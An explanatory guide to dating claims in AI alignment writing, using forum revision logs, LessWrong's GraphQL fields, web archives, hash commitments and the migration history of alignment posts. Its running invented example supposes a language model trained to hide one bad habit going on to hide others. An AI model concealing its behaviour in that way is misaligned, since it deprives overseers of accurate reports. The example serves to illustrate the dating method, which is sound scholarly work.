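# How to establish when a claim about AI alignment was written, from forum edit histories, web archives and preprint versions

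## What has to be dated, and what counts as proof of a date

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Much of its literature is conceptual, and writers argue about how a system will behave, sometimes years before anyone can run the experiment. When an experiment finally produces a relevant result, people go back to the old text and say that its author predicted it. The result tests the author's claim only if the author wrote the claim first. A claim written or reworded afterwards may simply describe the result, which makes the match much weaker evidence for the argument.

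Philosophers of science distinguish predictions from accommodations. In the older usage given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), an empirical consequence of a theory is a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation if somebody had. Predictivism is the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when it was predicted than when it was accommodated.

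The meaning of "first" is disputed. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, describes two accounts of when evidence is novel for a theory. On the temporal account, it is novel if it was "not known" when the theorist proposed the theory. On the heuristic account, it is novel if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it. An author who wrote before anyone knew the result cannot have built the claim to fit it, so an early enough date satisfies both accounts. A claim written after the result was known fails the temporal test but may still pass the heuristic one, because its author may not have heard of the result. Outsiders can often check when a sentence existed but rarely what its author had heard, so the practical work is mostly about dates.

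### Where alignment arguments first appear

LessWrong is a public web forum about human reasoning and decision-making, with a strong interest in AI. In 2018, its team launched the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site for alignment research that runs on the same code and database. In the forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the team counted about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments by 2021. The team also said it built a forum because it now saw more promise in a site with "immediate publication" and open rating by readers than in journals and conferences, which might once have served the field best.

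Immediate publication can make a text harder to date. According to the copy of *Welcome & FAQ!* on the companion site GreaterWrong, every new Alignment Forum post or comment also goes up on LessWrong automatically, and forum members can promote a LessWrong text to the Alignment Forum at any time after it appears. When a non-member submits a post, it goes live on LessWrong at once, and the author can edit it while reviewers take up to three days to decide whether to accept it to the Alignment Forum. The same text can therefore appear at two addresses, and its wording when promoted may differ from its wording when first posted.

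The more technical work, and some of the conceptual work, goes to arXiv, a free repository of research papers. Its moderators check that a paper fits its subject area and has scholarly value, but they do not peer-review it. According to Scientific American, papers typically appear on arXiv within a day, while authors frequently wait half a year or more for a journal. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which surveys papers on the alignment of AI with human values, lists the "widespread practice" of quick uploads without peer review among the difficulties of sampling that literature. Authors can replace a paper after posting it, and arXiv stores each text as a numbered version.

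In *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv announced that its computer science category will consider a position paper (a paper that argues for a view) or a review article only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted it. So if an alignment position paper in that category dates from after October 2025, its arXiv date may be months later than the writing. The first public wording will probably be on a forum or a personal site instead.

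The last of the four services, the Wayback Machine, holds copies of the others' pages. Run by the non-profit Internet Archive, it has been saving web pages since 1996 and passed one trillion in October 2025 (Internet Archive, *One Trillion Web Pages Archived*, 2025). Edwards (2026), who manages the Archive's infrastructure, puts the rate at 800 million pages a day. Each stored copy, or capture, is labelled with the time the archive fetched it, and the page's author cannot change that label. Any given page may still be missing from the archive. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, said at the trillion-page celebration that more services now block its access.

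### Four dates for one sentence

A text has at least four dates: the day its author wrote it, the day the author first showed it to somebody privately, the day it became public, and the day somebody last changed it. Most web pages show only one date, and readers tend to take it as the date of everything on the page. The following invented example shows how far apart a text's dates can be.

Ines, a researcher, writes in her notes about a language model called Corvid-2: "If anyone trains Corvid-2 to hide one bad habit, it will hide others as well." On 1 June a laboratory posts a preprint that reports exactly this behaviour. Did Ines predict it?

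| Date | What Ines does | Did she predict the result? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Writes the sentence in her private notes | Yes, but only she can vouch for it |
| 20 April | Emails a draft to two colleagues | Yes, if a colleague still has the email |
| 20 May | Publishes the post on LessWrong | Yes, by twelve days, going by the date of the preprint |
| 2 September | Edits the paragraph that holds the sentence | No, if the sentence took its present form only then |

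A visitor to the page in October sees "20 May" at the top and the September wording below it. That date is correct for the post but may not be the date of the claim, meaning the specific statement in the specific words on which the credit rests. The edit date can also mislead. If Ines corrected a spelling mistake in September and left the sentence alone, "last edited 2 September" is irrelevant to the age of her claim, and a sceptic would be wrong to cite it against her. Telling the two situations apart requires the earlier text, either from the site's own revision log (its stored list of successive versions) or from a copy that somebody else made.

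In principle, anyone can check the publication date, but checking the private dates depends on what Ines and her colleagues kept. People often remember an idea well but its wording poorly. Her colleagues may sincerely recall that she "said this in April" when the April draft had a vaguer sentence in the same place.

### The latest and the earliest possible date

It is rarely possible to find the exact day on which someone first wrote a sentence. Usually the evidence gives only a latest and an earliest possible date, a pair of limits that archaeologists and historians have long used. The latest possible date (*terminus ante quem*) is the date by which the evidence shows that the wording already existed. The earliest possible date (*terminus post quem*) is the date before which nobody can have written it.

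Coins in a grave are the textbook example. If a burial contains a coin securely dated to 1595, the burial took place in 1595 or later. A second coin from 1588 doesn't change that limit, because people can bury old coins, but one securely dated to 1625 would move it forward to 1625. Evidence can also set a latest possible date. If builders demolished some foundations to make way for a city wall that was finished in 650, the demolition happened by 650, perhaps long before.

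Sentences work the same way. Suppose a reader in October has no access to Ines's notes or email. Her sentence names Corvid-2, and the developer first announced that name on 14 February, so the sentence is no older than that (assuming Ines had no inside knowledge of the name). On 24 May a commenter quoted the sentence in full, in a comment that nobody has changed since. The reader can therefore place the wording between 14 February and 24 May without knowing anything about 3 March.

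In symbols, let $w$ be the unknown time of the wording, $e$ the earliest possible date, $l$ the latest possible date and $c$ the cut-off, which is the date of the result that the claim must precede. The evidence gives

$$e \le w \le l,$$

and there are three cases:

- If $l < c$, the wording existed before the result.
- If $e > c$, the wording came after the result.
- Otherwise the evidence does not settle the order.

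With the preprint's date as the cut-off, Ines's sentence falls under the first case, since 24 May is before 1 June. Further evidence can narrow the range but not widen it. If a colleague's copy of the April email has the same words, it moves $l$ back to 20 April. Another comment from July would leave $l$ unchanged, as the older coin did. If new evidence puts $e$ later than $l$, at least one piece of evidence has been misdated.

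A common mistake is to treat the latest possible date as the date of writing. If the oldest archived copy of a page is from August, it shows only that the text existed by then. The archive may not have captured the page earlier.

The other mistake is to apply one sentence's earliest possible date to a neighbouring sentence. Suppose Ines's post also contained a paragraph about an event in July. That paragraph dates from July or later, but the sentence about Corvid-2 could be months older, since people add paragraphs to old posts. A mention of an event sets an earliest date only for the words that depend on it, unless there is separate reason to think the author wrote the whole page at once.

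### What a hash is

If a claim has to stay private for a while, for instance because the author is still working on the paper, a hash lets the author fix the date of the text without showing it to anyone. According to the definitions collected in the *hash function* entry of the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a hash function takes a string of bits of any length and returns a string of fixed length, which can serve as a "fingerprint" of the file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always returns 64 hexadecimal characters. The output begins 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Changing one letter to a capital changes the whole string, and so would adding a comma or an invisible line break.

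NIST requires the hash functions it approves to have two properties. They must be one-way, meaning that it is computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a given output, so an author can publish the hash of a text and keep the text private. They must also be collision resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. Without collision resistance, an author could prepare two essays with the same hash, one forecasting success and the other failure, and later reveal whichever turned out right.

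Suppose Ines posts the hash of her draft somewhere that records the time reliably, then releases the draft in June. Anyone can hash the draft with the same function, and if the result matches the string she posted, that exact draft existed when she posted it. People call this a hash commitment. The hash itself contains no time, so the date comes entirely from the place where she posted it. If the secret is only "yes" or "no", a reader can hash both words and see which one matches, so people usually add a long random string to the text before hashing it.

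### Copy the sentence, then fix the cut-off

The first step is to copy the exact sentence being credited. A paraphrase is unreliable because people who paraphrase an old claim already know how things turned out, and their wording drifts towards the result. For example, "Models may sometimes conceal behaviour" becomes "she predicted that concealment would generalise", and the paraphrase is then given the original sentence's date.

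The copy should keep every "may", "probably" and "in large models", since a later edit to one of those words can turn a guess into a forecast or the reverse. It should also include any definition the sentence depends on that the author gave elsewhere in the text. An author who redefines "hide" in September changes the claim without editing the sentence. If a claim takes two sentences to state, it dates from whichever was written later. An exact copy, unlike a paraphrase, also makes it possible to search for the wording in comments, archives and old versions.

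The next step is to set the cut-off, ideally before looking at any evidence of the claim's age. Someone who already knows that the post went up on 20 May will find good reasons for a cut-off on whichever side of that date they prefer.

The obvious choice is the day the result became public, which for Ines is 1 June, but the laboratory knew the result earlier. Suppose the team saw the numbers on 2 May, presented them to colleagues at other institutions on 9 May, and spent the rest of the month writing. Ines published on 20 May. She may have heard about the experiment from somebody at the talk, which is a real possibility in a small field like alignment research, where people read one another's drafts, or she may have known nothing about it. Her post precedes the preprint in either case, so the dates alone cannot show that it was independent. On the temporal account that Barnes describes, what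 matters is whether anyone knew the evidence when the author proposed the theory, which favours 2 May. Going by what Ines herself could have known favours some date between 2 May and 1 June, depending on whom she talks to.

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events for points, had a similar problem because forecasters could collect points on a question whose answer was already emerging. An older guideline, since marked obsolete, advised closing some questions retroactively, as of a time before the answer began to emerge. For questions of the form "will N events happen by date Y", which come closer to an answer with each event, it suggested that the question's writer could set the closing some time before the threshold. Experimental results often arrive in stages too, with a pilot followed by the full study. If the pilot already pointed clearly to the answer, the cut-off should be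 set at the pilot.

Outsiders seldom know when a team first saw its results, but they can also put limits on that date. The team can't have run an experiment on a model before it had access to that model. If the paper was submitted to a conference, the team had at least a draft of the result by the submission deadline. A dated talk or public code repository may show that the result existed even earlier. If the laboratory thanks Ines in the acknowledgements for comments on a draft, she knew the result before the preprint appeared.

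This usually gives two cut-offs, an early one $c_1$ for when somebody first knew the result and a late one $c_2$ for when the public did. A claim precedes the result by either cut-off if its latest possible date is before $c_1$, and by neither if its earliest possible date is after $c_2$. A claim shown to date from between the two preceded publication, but its independence remains unproved. Ines can't show that her claim predates 2 May with the commenter's quotation alone, but she can with the April email.

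Contact in the opposite direction is harmless. If the laboratory read Ines's draft in April and designed its experiment to test her claim, the claim still came first and the result bears directly on it.

### Two ways to be wrong

Someone dating a claim can wrongly credit one written after the result, or wrongly deny credit to one written before it. False credit mostly comes from trusting the page date of a text that was later edited, relying on a paraphrase that is more specific than the original, or using the result's publication date as the cut-off when news of it had been circulating for weeks. False denial tends to come from treating the earliest surviving copy as the first. This typically happens when someone uses the arXiv date for an argument that had been on a forum for a year, or the publication date for a memo that had already been in a company's files.

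Reducing one error makes the other more likely. Someone who accepts only public, independently stored copies will almost never credit hindsight, but will regularly deny deserved credit to people who wrote in private or on sites that the archives missed. Accepting authors' recollections denies fewer people the credit they deserve but credits more hindsight. False credit is probably worse, because people use track records to decide whose untested arguments to take seriously, and an author who revises claims after the fact can build a spotless record. That is a reason to withhold credit when proof is missing, but saying that the author wrote the claim afterwards requires evidence that its earliest possible date is later than the cut-off.

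## Reading the date and revision log of a LessWrong or Alignment Forum post

To date a particular sentence in a LessWrong post, a reader needs earlier versions of the text, or at least the time of the last change. LessWrong's database can store both, but it is less clear how much of this an ordinary visitor can see.

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum both run on Forum Magnum, so what follows applies to both. The code is public, and according to its README, the LessWrong team wrote it in 2017 to replace the original site, which ran on a hard-to-maintain offshoot of reddit's code.

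### The dates in the database

Browsers and other programs fetch LessWrong's data through GraphQL, a query language in which each request names the fields it wants. The full list of available fields is the schema. A copy of LessWrong's schema appears in Docs.rs' *List of all items*, on a site that hosts documentation for software packages written in the Rust language. For posts it includes these fields:

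| Field | What the name suggests | Value for dating a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| createdAt | When the post's record began, usually as a draft | Low, since the draft may have been empty |
| postedAt | When the post became public | Good only if the sentence has not changed since |
| modifiedAt | When the record last changed | Good if it is earlier than the cut-off |
| afDate | When the post joined the Alignment Forum | Low, since the text may be much older |
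| draft | Whether the post is a draft now | None alone |
| wasEverUndrafted | Whether the author has ever published it | None alone, but a clue to a withdrawn post |

The middle column is inferred from the field names. Docs.rs' *lesspub-schema 1.0.1*, the front page of the same package, describes the schema as partial and counts one documented item out of 7,391. The schema also has a field called postedAtFormatted, which suggests that postedAt is the date readers see, but the schema does not define it that way.

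The creation date is the most likely to mislead in an author's favour, by making a claim look older than it is. If Ines opened a blank draft on 3 March and typed her sentence about Corvid-2 on 19 May, createdAt would presumably be 3 March. That date would show only that she had started a post by then, possibly on another subject.

The modification date is more useful, but it can only show that text existed by a certain date. If modifiedAt changes whenever anybody edits the text, a value of 22 May means the words now on the page were there on 22 May, and Ines has her proof without any revision log. If the value is 2 September, the sentence may still be older. The field's name doesn't guarantee that every text edit updates it, so that needs checking.

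The schema has one type of post, with a yes-or-no field called af and a date called afDate for the Alignment Forum. This suggests that a post promoted from LessWrong remains a single record that both sites display. If so, an edit would change both pages at once, and matching text on the two sites would be only one piece of evidence. A matching page on GreaterWrong isn't independent evidence either, because GreaterWrong displays LessWrong's posts. Its page for an old post can include a note that the author added last year.

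### Asking for the dates

Anyone can try a query in GraphiQL, an interactive page that LessWrong offers for this purpose at the path /graphiql on its own domain. The *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* explains how to use it and includes a sample query that returns postedAt for a list of posts. To get the dates of a single post, a reader needs its identifier, the string of letters and digits that follows "posts" in its address. A query along these lines should then work:

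```
{
  post(input: {selector: {_id: "POST_ID"}}) {
    result {
      title
      createdAt
      postedAt
      modifiedAt
      afDate
    }
  }
}
```

A single-post query in the package's source code on Docs.rs has the same structure, requesting createdAt, postedAt and modifiedAt as three separate times. It treats each as optional, so a program using it has to handle missing dates. An empty modifiedAt would therefore not prove that nobody has edited the post.

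The interface changes, so queries that once worked may fail. When a reader pointed out an outdated step in the tutorial, its author agreed and added that other things had changed over the previous seven years. If the server rejects a query, GraphiQL's side panel shows the current fields.

The source code gives times in UTC, the international reference time, which matters when a claim and a result are close together. If Ines had published at 11.30 pm on 31 May in San Francisco, the database time would be 6.30 am on 1 June. A reader who compared that date with a preprint's "1 June" might think the two texts appeared at the same time, when one came hours before the other. Comparing two such times requires converting both to the same time zone first.

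A query returns the database's current values, and a later edit could change modifiedAt, so anyone relying on the result should save it with the current text and the time of the request. LessWrong offers most pages in Markdown, a plain-text format, and explains how to request it in a guide for AI agents and other automated readers. Plain text is easier to compare word by word than a web page, and its hash doesn't depend on the page's layout.

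### The revision system as LessWrong introduced it

The revision system dates from early 2019. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, had recently published new editions of two books of essays, *Map and Territory* and *How to Actually Change Your Mind*. The essays were also LessWrong posts, and a developer at the site updated the posts to match the books. Many of the comments criticised wording that the new editions had corrected, so the developer made the earlier versions available and marked the comments that referred to them.

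A small history icon appeared beside the date of any post with past versions. Clicking it opened a list of the versions since publication, from which the reader could choose. At first this worked only on desktop computers and only for the posts in those two books. The developer planned to extend it to everybody soon, so that people could link to the current version of an article and know that the linked text would never change, which an ordinary link does not guarantee.

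Each change was to have one of three grades, borrowed from the way programmers number software releases:

- A major update changes the text so much that old comments may no longer apply to it, and the site marks them as outdated.
- A minor update adds something that readers should hear about but leaves old comments and links valid.
- A patch is a small correction, such as a typo, and nobody receives a notification.

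A link to a specific version would show the original text even after a patch, so the site must keep the text from before the patch. But when a reader asked whether every edit would appear in the history, the developer said that by default edits would not, and that authors would tick a special option when they had made significant changes. The site would therefore store more than it displayed, and a short history would not mean that the author had made few changes.

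Hidden patches can also make an honest author look bad. Suppose that Ines softened her sentence for publication on 20 May to "it may hide others as well", restored "will" two days later as a patch, and added a new section on 2 September as a minor update. The complete log would look like this, with version numbers in the usual software style:

| Version | Saved | Wording | In the displayed history? |
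|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | 20 May | "it may hide others as well" | Yes |
| 1.0.1 | 22 May | "it will hide others as well" | No |
| 1.1.0 | 2 September | "it will hide others as well" | Yes |

Ines changed "may" to "will" ten days before the laboratory's preprint came out on 1 June. To a reader who sees only the displayed versions, with "may" on 20 May and "will" on 2 September, it looks as if she strengthened her claim after seeing the result. Those versions establish only that she made the change between the two dates, so they don't show whether it came before or after the preprint.

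The example also shows that the grade of a change is a poor guide to its importance. The author picks the grade, and an important edit can be as small as replacing "may" with "will". The schema's changeMetrics field, which presumably measures how much text changed in each version, is also a poor guide. The only safe method is to search for the exact sentence in each stored version.

Every version up to the cut-off is worth checking, because an author can delete a sentence and later restore it, and the schema includes a command for reverting a post to an earlier version. The sentence was written no later than the date of the first stored version that contains it. An earlier version without the sentence shows that the page did not contain it then, but does not set an earliest possible date, because the author may already have written it in a draft or another post.

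### Edits made before the log existed

Because the log starts in 2019, it provides limited evidence about older posts. For a post in one of the two books, the developer promised access to past versions, which should include the text that the new edition replaced. But that text may not be the original. If the author revised an essay in 2010 and again in 2014, the oldest stored version might be the 2014 text.

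Posts outside the two books had no public history when the system started. If an author rewrote one in 2016, today's log might begin with the rewritten text. Forum Magnum may have recorded some edits between 2017 and 2019 without showing them publicly, since developers normally have to build storage for versions before they can display them. The announcement gave no date for the first stored edit.

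The team created the Forum Magnum software in 2017, so it cannot have recorded a 2007 edit at the time. If the log dates a version to 2007, somebody must have copied that date from an older site or filled it in from the publication date. The schema has several fields with names that begin with "legacy", which probably identify posts from the earlier system. An imported date may well be the correct publication date, but it can't show that the text stayed unchanged between publication and import.

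A revision log with only one version is weak evidence that a LessWrong post from 2012 was never edited. The same log would be better evidence for a post from 2022, if it also lists small edits.

### Who can see the past versions now

The newer of LessWrong's two official ways for a program to read the site doesn't seem to provide a post's past versions. Version 2.0.0 of the site's guide for automated readers lists addresses for posts, comments, tags, users, search results and drafts that an author has chosen to share, but none for earlier versions of a post.

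GraphQL does have such a route, at least by name. The schema on Docs.rs includes queries called revision and revisions, and another called RevisionsDiff, which takes an earlier and a later version and presumably returns the differences between them. A post also has its own list of revisions, and its contents field accepts a version number. To ask for a post's list of versions, one could try:

```
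{
  post(input: {selector: {_id: "POST_ID"}}) {
    result {
      revisions(limit: 100) {
        _id
        editedAt
        draft
        commitMessage
      }
    }
  }
}
```

For each version, `editedAt` should give the time, `draft` should show whether it was a draft, and `commitMessage` should hold any description the author gave of the change. If the request returns the list, the reader can add the `html` field to get the text of each version.

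It is unconfirmed whether this request works for members of the public. A schema lists the data a program can request, but the server can still reject the request or return an empty field if the user lacks permission. Forum Magnum has a permissions system, but neither the schema nor the introductory file for the code specifies who may read old versions of a post. It is also unconfirmed whether the history icon still works as it did in 2019, or whether every author's posts now have one.

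A refusal or an empty list can mean that the post has no past versions or that the reader lacks permission to see them. To help tell which, the reader can run the same query on a post that certainly has past versions, such as an essay from the two books whose icon opens a list. If the query returns versions for that essay but none for the post in question, the empty result is stronger evidence that the post has no stored past versions, though it may still have had changes that the site never stored.

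It is just as uncertain whether the site stores every small edit today. The introductory file describes a function called makeEditable, which developers use to add a long text field. The function keeps that field in sync with a table called Revisions, as one would expect if each saved change created a new entry. The schema also has a command that autosaves a revision while someone is writing. Neither shows that the site keeps every entry permanently, or that it always records two quick corrections as separate entries.

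Anyone who needs a firmer answer can run a private copy of the software. LessWrong's README explains how to start one with an empty database and advises creating at least two users, because the first becomes an administrator and the second sees the site as ordinary users do. A tester could publish a post as the first user, correct one letter, and check whether the second user can retrieve the original. Setup takes work because the instructions have gaps, including missing database settings. The result might also differ from the live site, which keeps most of its configuration in its own database. The test would also cover only the current code, which may treat edits differently from the code of 2020.

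It is often simpler to ask the LessWrong team or the author, who can presumably see more of a post's history than a stranger can. A screenshot from the author is weaker evidence than a version anybody can open, because the author gains from an early date. An answer from the team would be better than the author's screenshot, since the team usually has no stake in who predicted what.

### When a post goes back to draft

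An author can move a published post back to draft and publish it again later. To date a claim in such a post, a reader needs to know which date the page displays after republication and whether the public history includes changes the author made while the post was hidden.

Suppose Ines publishes a post on 20 May, withdraws it on 3 June, rewrites it with the laboratory's preprint open, and republishes it on 10 June. If the site keeps the first publication date, the page shows 20 May above text written in June, and she gets false credit for having written it earlier. If the site resets the date to 10 June, she may lose credit for a sentence she first published on 20 May.

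The field wasEverUndrafted suggests that the software distinguishes a post's first publication from later ones. Developers might use that distinction to preserve the original date, or for something else, such as not notifying subscribers twice. It is unconfirmed whether republishing a post changes postedAt. Earlier versions of the software may also have handled the date differently, so testing today's code wouldn't necessarily settle the date of a post that its author republished in 2021.

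Comments sometimes show that a post's date has changed. If a post dated 10 June has comments from 21 May, either the site reset its date or somebody changed it by hand. An old date above new text is harder to notice. The history that the developer described in 2019 covered versions since publication, and each version in the schema has its own draft field, so the public list may omit edits made while the post was a draft. The republished text should still appear, at least as the current version, and its editedAt time might show that it is from June. A long gap between versions followed by a large change is a reason to look for an outside copy from before the gap.

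### A worked example: "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes"

In November 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, published *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay about why it is hard to state a wish safely. The essay is now a LessWrong post, and people still cite it in arguments about what he foresaw. The post now opens with a bracketed paragraph, placed before the essay, that ends "EY, May 2024".

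The essay imagines the Outcome Pump, a small time machine that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the owner tells the device to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the owner forbids explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each repair leaves out something else the owner cares about, and Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

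In the bracketed note he objects that people were then presenting the essay as proof that he and MIRI had expected superintelligent machines to have great difficulty understanding or predicting human values. He denies having held that view. He says the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values (roughly, how long a full description of them would have to be), and so bears on how much one must get right to make a superintelligence want the right things, not on what such a system could understand. He adds that the example isn't about an AI at all.

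Commenters were already linking to the essay in October 2023, under a post by Matthew Barnett about this dispute. By then chatbots could answer many everyday moral questions sensibly. That would count against the essay if it had predicted that machines would fail to understand human values, and in its favor if it had predicted that understanding would come easily and the difficulty would lie elsewhere. The date of each sentence therefore affects how one judges the author.

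Here is what the page itself supports:

| Words | Earliest possible date | Latest possible date | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bracketed note | 2013, because it names MIRI | The day somebody reads or saves the page | May 2024, on the author's word |
| The comparison with "Artificial Addition" | November 2007, the date of the essay of that name | The day somebody reads or saves the page | November 2007, from the page date |
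| "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality" | None from the sentence itself | The day somebody reads or saves the page | November 2007, from the page date |

Yudkowsky typed the date in the note himself, so it isn't a record made by the site, but he had little to gain from a false one. An author who wanted undeserved credit would have chosen an earlier date or none. The note also uses the name MIRI, which the Singularity Institute adopted in 2013, so it could not have been written in 2007. If the database's modifiedAt field turned out to be earlier than May 2024, either the typed date would be wrong or the field would not follow edits to the text.

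The rest of the essay probably dates from 2007, though this can't be proved from the page alone. Everything in it is consistent with that year. Its only reference to a news story is to Terri Schiavo, whose case was in the news in 2005, and the essays it names are from the same month as this one. The oldest post that links to it is dated 25 November 2007, which is evidence that the essay existed by then, although somebody could have added the link later. None of this establishes when any particular sentence was written, because an author could have replaced "an entire human morality" in 2015 without leaving an anachronism.

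The revision log may not show the essay's original wording. The essay isn't in either of the two books that the revision system first covered, and it is ten years older than the software. Even if the log is public and complete from 2019 onwards, its first version would show the text as of 2019. It could still show whether Yudkowsky changed anything else when he added the note, and a 2019 version would predate the dispute by several years. An animated version of the essay, announced on LessWrong in September 2023, might help in the same way if its narration keeps the original sentences.

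The explicit distinction between whether a machine understands human values and whether it wants to act on them comes from the note, which was written in 2024, when the relevant behaviour of chatbots was common knowledge. If the note had no signature, a reader who trusted the date at the top would date it to 2007. Yudkowsky would then seem to have drawn the distinction, and explained which question his argument was about, sixteen years before the dispute. The words "superintelligence" and "understand" appear in the note but not in the essay below it.

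A careful reader might catch the mistake even without the signature. The complaint that people are misrepresenting the article makes sense only if the article had been around for some time, and the name MIRI rules out any year before 2013. But those clues are consistent with any date across more than a decade, and a note from 2014 would have been a statement about the chatbots of 2023 made years in advance.

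The note may still be right about the essay. In the older text, Yudkowsky writes that "a genie must share the same values that led you to make the wish", which is a statement about what the genie wants. He also describes a safe genie as one that has all of its owner's criteria for judging outcomes. But the Outcome Pump understands nothing, so the story doesn't test whether a mind that understood its owner perfectly would still do harm. Anyone crediting Yudkowsky with the distinction in 2007 has to argue from the older text rather than the note, which is evidence of how he read his own essay in 2024.

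The "May 2024" signature at the top of the page covers only the bracketed paragraph, so it isn't evidence that Yudkowsky later rewrote the essay. To show that he changed the argument as well, a critic would need an older copy with different wording.

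## Finding the first version of a text that was moved or republished

"The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" is dated November 2007 on LessWrong, but the site only opened in February 2009, so the page that people now cite is a copy. In 2007 Yudkowsky was writing for Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, and he later moved his posts from there to LessWrong.

Older writing on alignment has often moved to a new address because a site closed or switched software, or because somebody collected a set of essays. The date on the copy depends on how the text moved. In an import, a site's developers copy records from one database to another, usually with their dates. An imported page can therefore show an old date above words written later, and readers may credit a claim to a time before it was made. In a repost, somebody pastes the text into a new post, which normally gets that day's date.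 The whole text then looks newer than it is, and readers may wrongly deny that a claim in it was made earlier.

### Tracing a text to its first address

The quickest clue is a note from the author, although the note may need dating too. On the *Overcoming Bias* page of his website, Yudkowsky (2008) explains that he moved his old posts to LessWrong "for seed content" and forwarded their addresses. The page has a 2008 copyright notice, but it mentions May 2009 and uses the name MIRI, which was adopted in 2013, so some of it was written in 2013 or later.

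Forwarding keeps old links working, but they lead to the current text. The blog Midas Oracle noticed that Yudkowsky's Overcoming Bias posts now led to LessWrong, while four 2007 posts by the economist Justin Wolfers were still on the original blog. To look for the earlier wording, a reader can copy the old address from the link instead of clicking it, and enter it in a web archive.

Old web addresses can be found in posts from the same period and in lists of links. The AI Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* page credits Andrew Hay with a complete list of Yudkowsky's posts on that blog, and the old LessWrong wiki has a table of articles by title and author. Such lists also help when a text's title has changed.

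A mirror is somebody else's copy of a site. It is useful if it stopped updating before the edit in question, which GreaterWrong did not.

### What survived each move

| Move | Original dates | Text | Comments | Earlier edit history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcoming Bias to LessWrong, 2009 | Yes | Yes, but some posts changed later | Yes, at least on some posts | No sign of any |
| Old LessWrong software to new, 2017–18 | Yes | Mostly; polls went missing | Yes, apparently without the mark for edited comments | Unconfirmed |
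| Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum to Alignment Forum, 2018 | Unconfirmed | Yes, according to the team | Apparently | Unconfirmed |
| Christiano's blog to forum sequences | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Arbital to LessWrong wiki, 2025 | Yes, on at least one page | Public pages only | Apparently | Unconfirmed |

### Overcoming Bias and the old LessWrong

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *FAQ*, Yudkowsky began posting on Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and his posts became the starting material for LessWrong in February 2009. The wiki's yearly tables of LessWrong articles begin with 2006, so the import evidently kept the original dates. Those dates don't show whether Yudkowsky revised the wording when the posts were moved. Readers' comments from before the launch also appear on LessWrong.

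LessWrong then changed its software. In *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20*, from September 2017, the organisers said they had already imported the old database into a test site called LesserWrong. If long-standing users voted for the change, the team would import everything posted since, merge the two sets and point the usual address at the new servers. The switch came in March 2018, according to a note at the top of Yudkowsky (2009), *About Less Wrong*. That page is dated 23 February 2009, so the note was added at least nine years after the page date. A post from the months between the beta and the switch may have appeared first on LesserWrong, so both addresses are worth searching.

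The import seems to have preserved most of what a reader needs. A user writing in *Beta First Impressions* found comments up to eight years old on their profile, and another mentioned that old posts still had their images. Someone else asked how to tell whether a comment had been edited, which the old site had shown. The questions and results of old polls had disappeared.

The team planned to keep backups of the old database. The backups contain private messages and email addresses, so the team did not promise to publish them, but it might be willing to look up the 2017 text of a single disputed post.

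On old LessWrong, an author who deleted an article could not restore it, and the wiki's advice was to paste its contents into a new article. A post dated 2012 could therefore be a second copy of one from 2011. The deleted original stayed readable at its own address, where the author could still edit it. It is unconfirmed whether the import included deleted articles.

The Effective Altruism Forum, a related site about how to do the most good, later adopted LessWrong's new software. The forum's team said in *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement* that it would transfer posts and accounts and redirect old links where necessary, so posts from before the switch need the same checks.

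### The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum and Christiano's essays

MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum to the public on 18 March 2015, for technical discussion of the problems on its research agenda. The Alignment Forum replaced it. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page, the new site launched in beta on 10 July 2018 and officially on 29 October.

*Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), the launch announcement on MIRI's blog, said that the team would close the old forum within weeks, had worked with MIRI to import "all the content", and had made sure that old addresses forwarded to the new ones. It did not mention dates or edit histories. It also credited MIRI with running the old forum "for the past two years", although the forum had been public for more than three and a half. Anyone who used that phrase to work out the earliest possible date for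 a post would rule out the real dates of the oldest posts.

One imported post can be used to check whether the import kept the original dates. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) quotes a paragraph from the forum's welcome post, about making machines pursue the goals their developers "actually intended". *Welcome new contributors*, now on the Alignment Forum, appears to be the same text. If so, its page date should be March 2015, and a date of October 2018 would mean that the import had reset it. The quotation also dates that one paragraph independently of the import, provided MIRI has not changed its own page.

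Some arguments on the old forum are probably older than the forum. According to its welcome post, many early users had previously belonged to a closed email group on decision theory or written on LessWrong. The first version of one of their arguments may therefore be in a private email.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, published many essays on his own blog, which the AI Alignment Forum's launch FAQ lists among the places already hosting alignment research. Some of his essays later appeared on the forum as a sequence, an ordered series of posts. It is unconfirmed whether the forum copies show the blog's dates or the dates of reposting, or whether anyone revised the essays for the new readership. Until someone has compared a forum copy with the blog version, the date on the copy should count only as a provisional latest date by which the argument was written.

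Arbital, a site for explanations of mathematics and alignment, may have another copy. A mirror's index of Arbital pages lists several by Christiano, including one that begins "My recent proposal". A word like "recent" can help date a repost because it is relative to the day the author wrote it. If the linked proposal is from 2015 and the page is dated 2018, the text is probably older than the page.

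### Arbital

Arbital's founders meant it to succeed Wikipedia, but the project ended in 2017. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* explains that the LessWrong team and MIRI moved Arbital's public pages into LessWrong's wiki in early 2025. Yudkowsky had written about a quarter of a million words on Arbital, mostly about alignment. The team planned to redirect Arbital's old addresses once he had approved the import.

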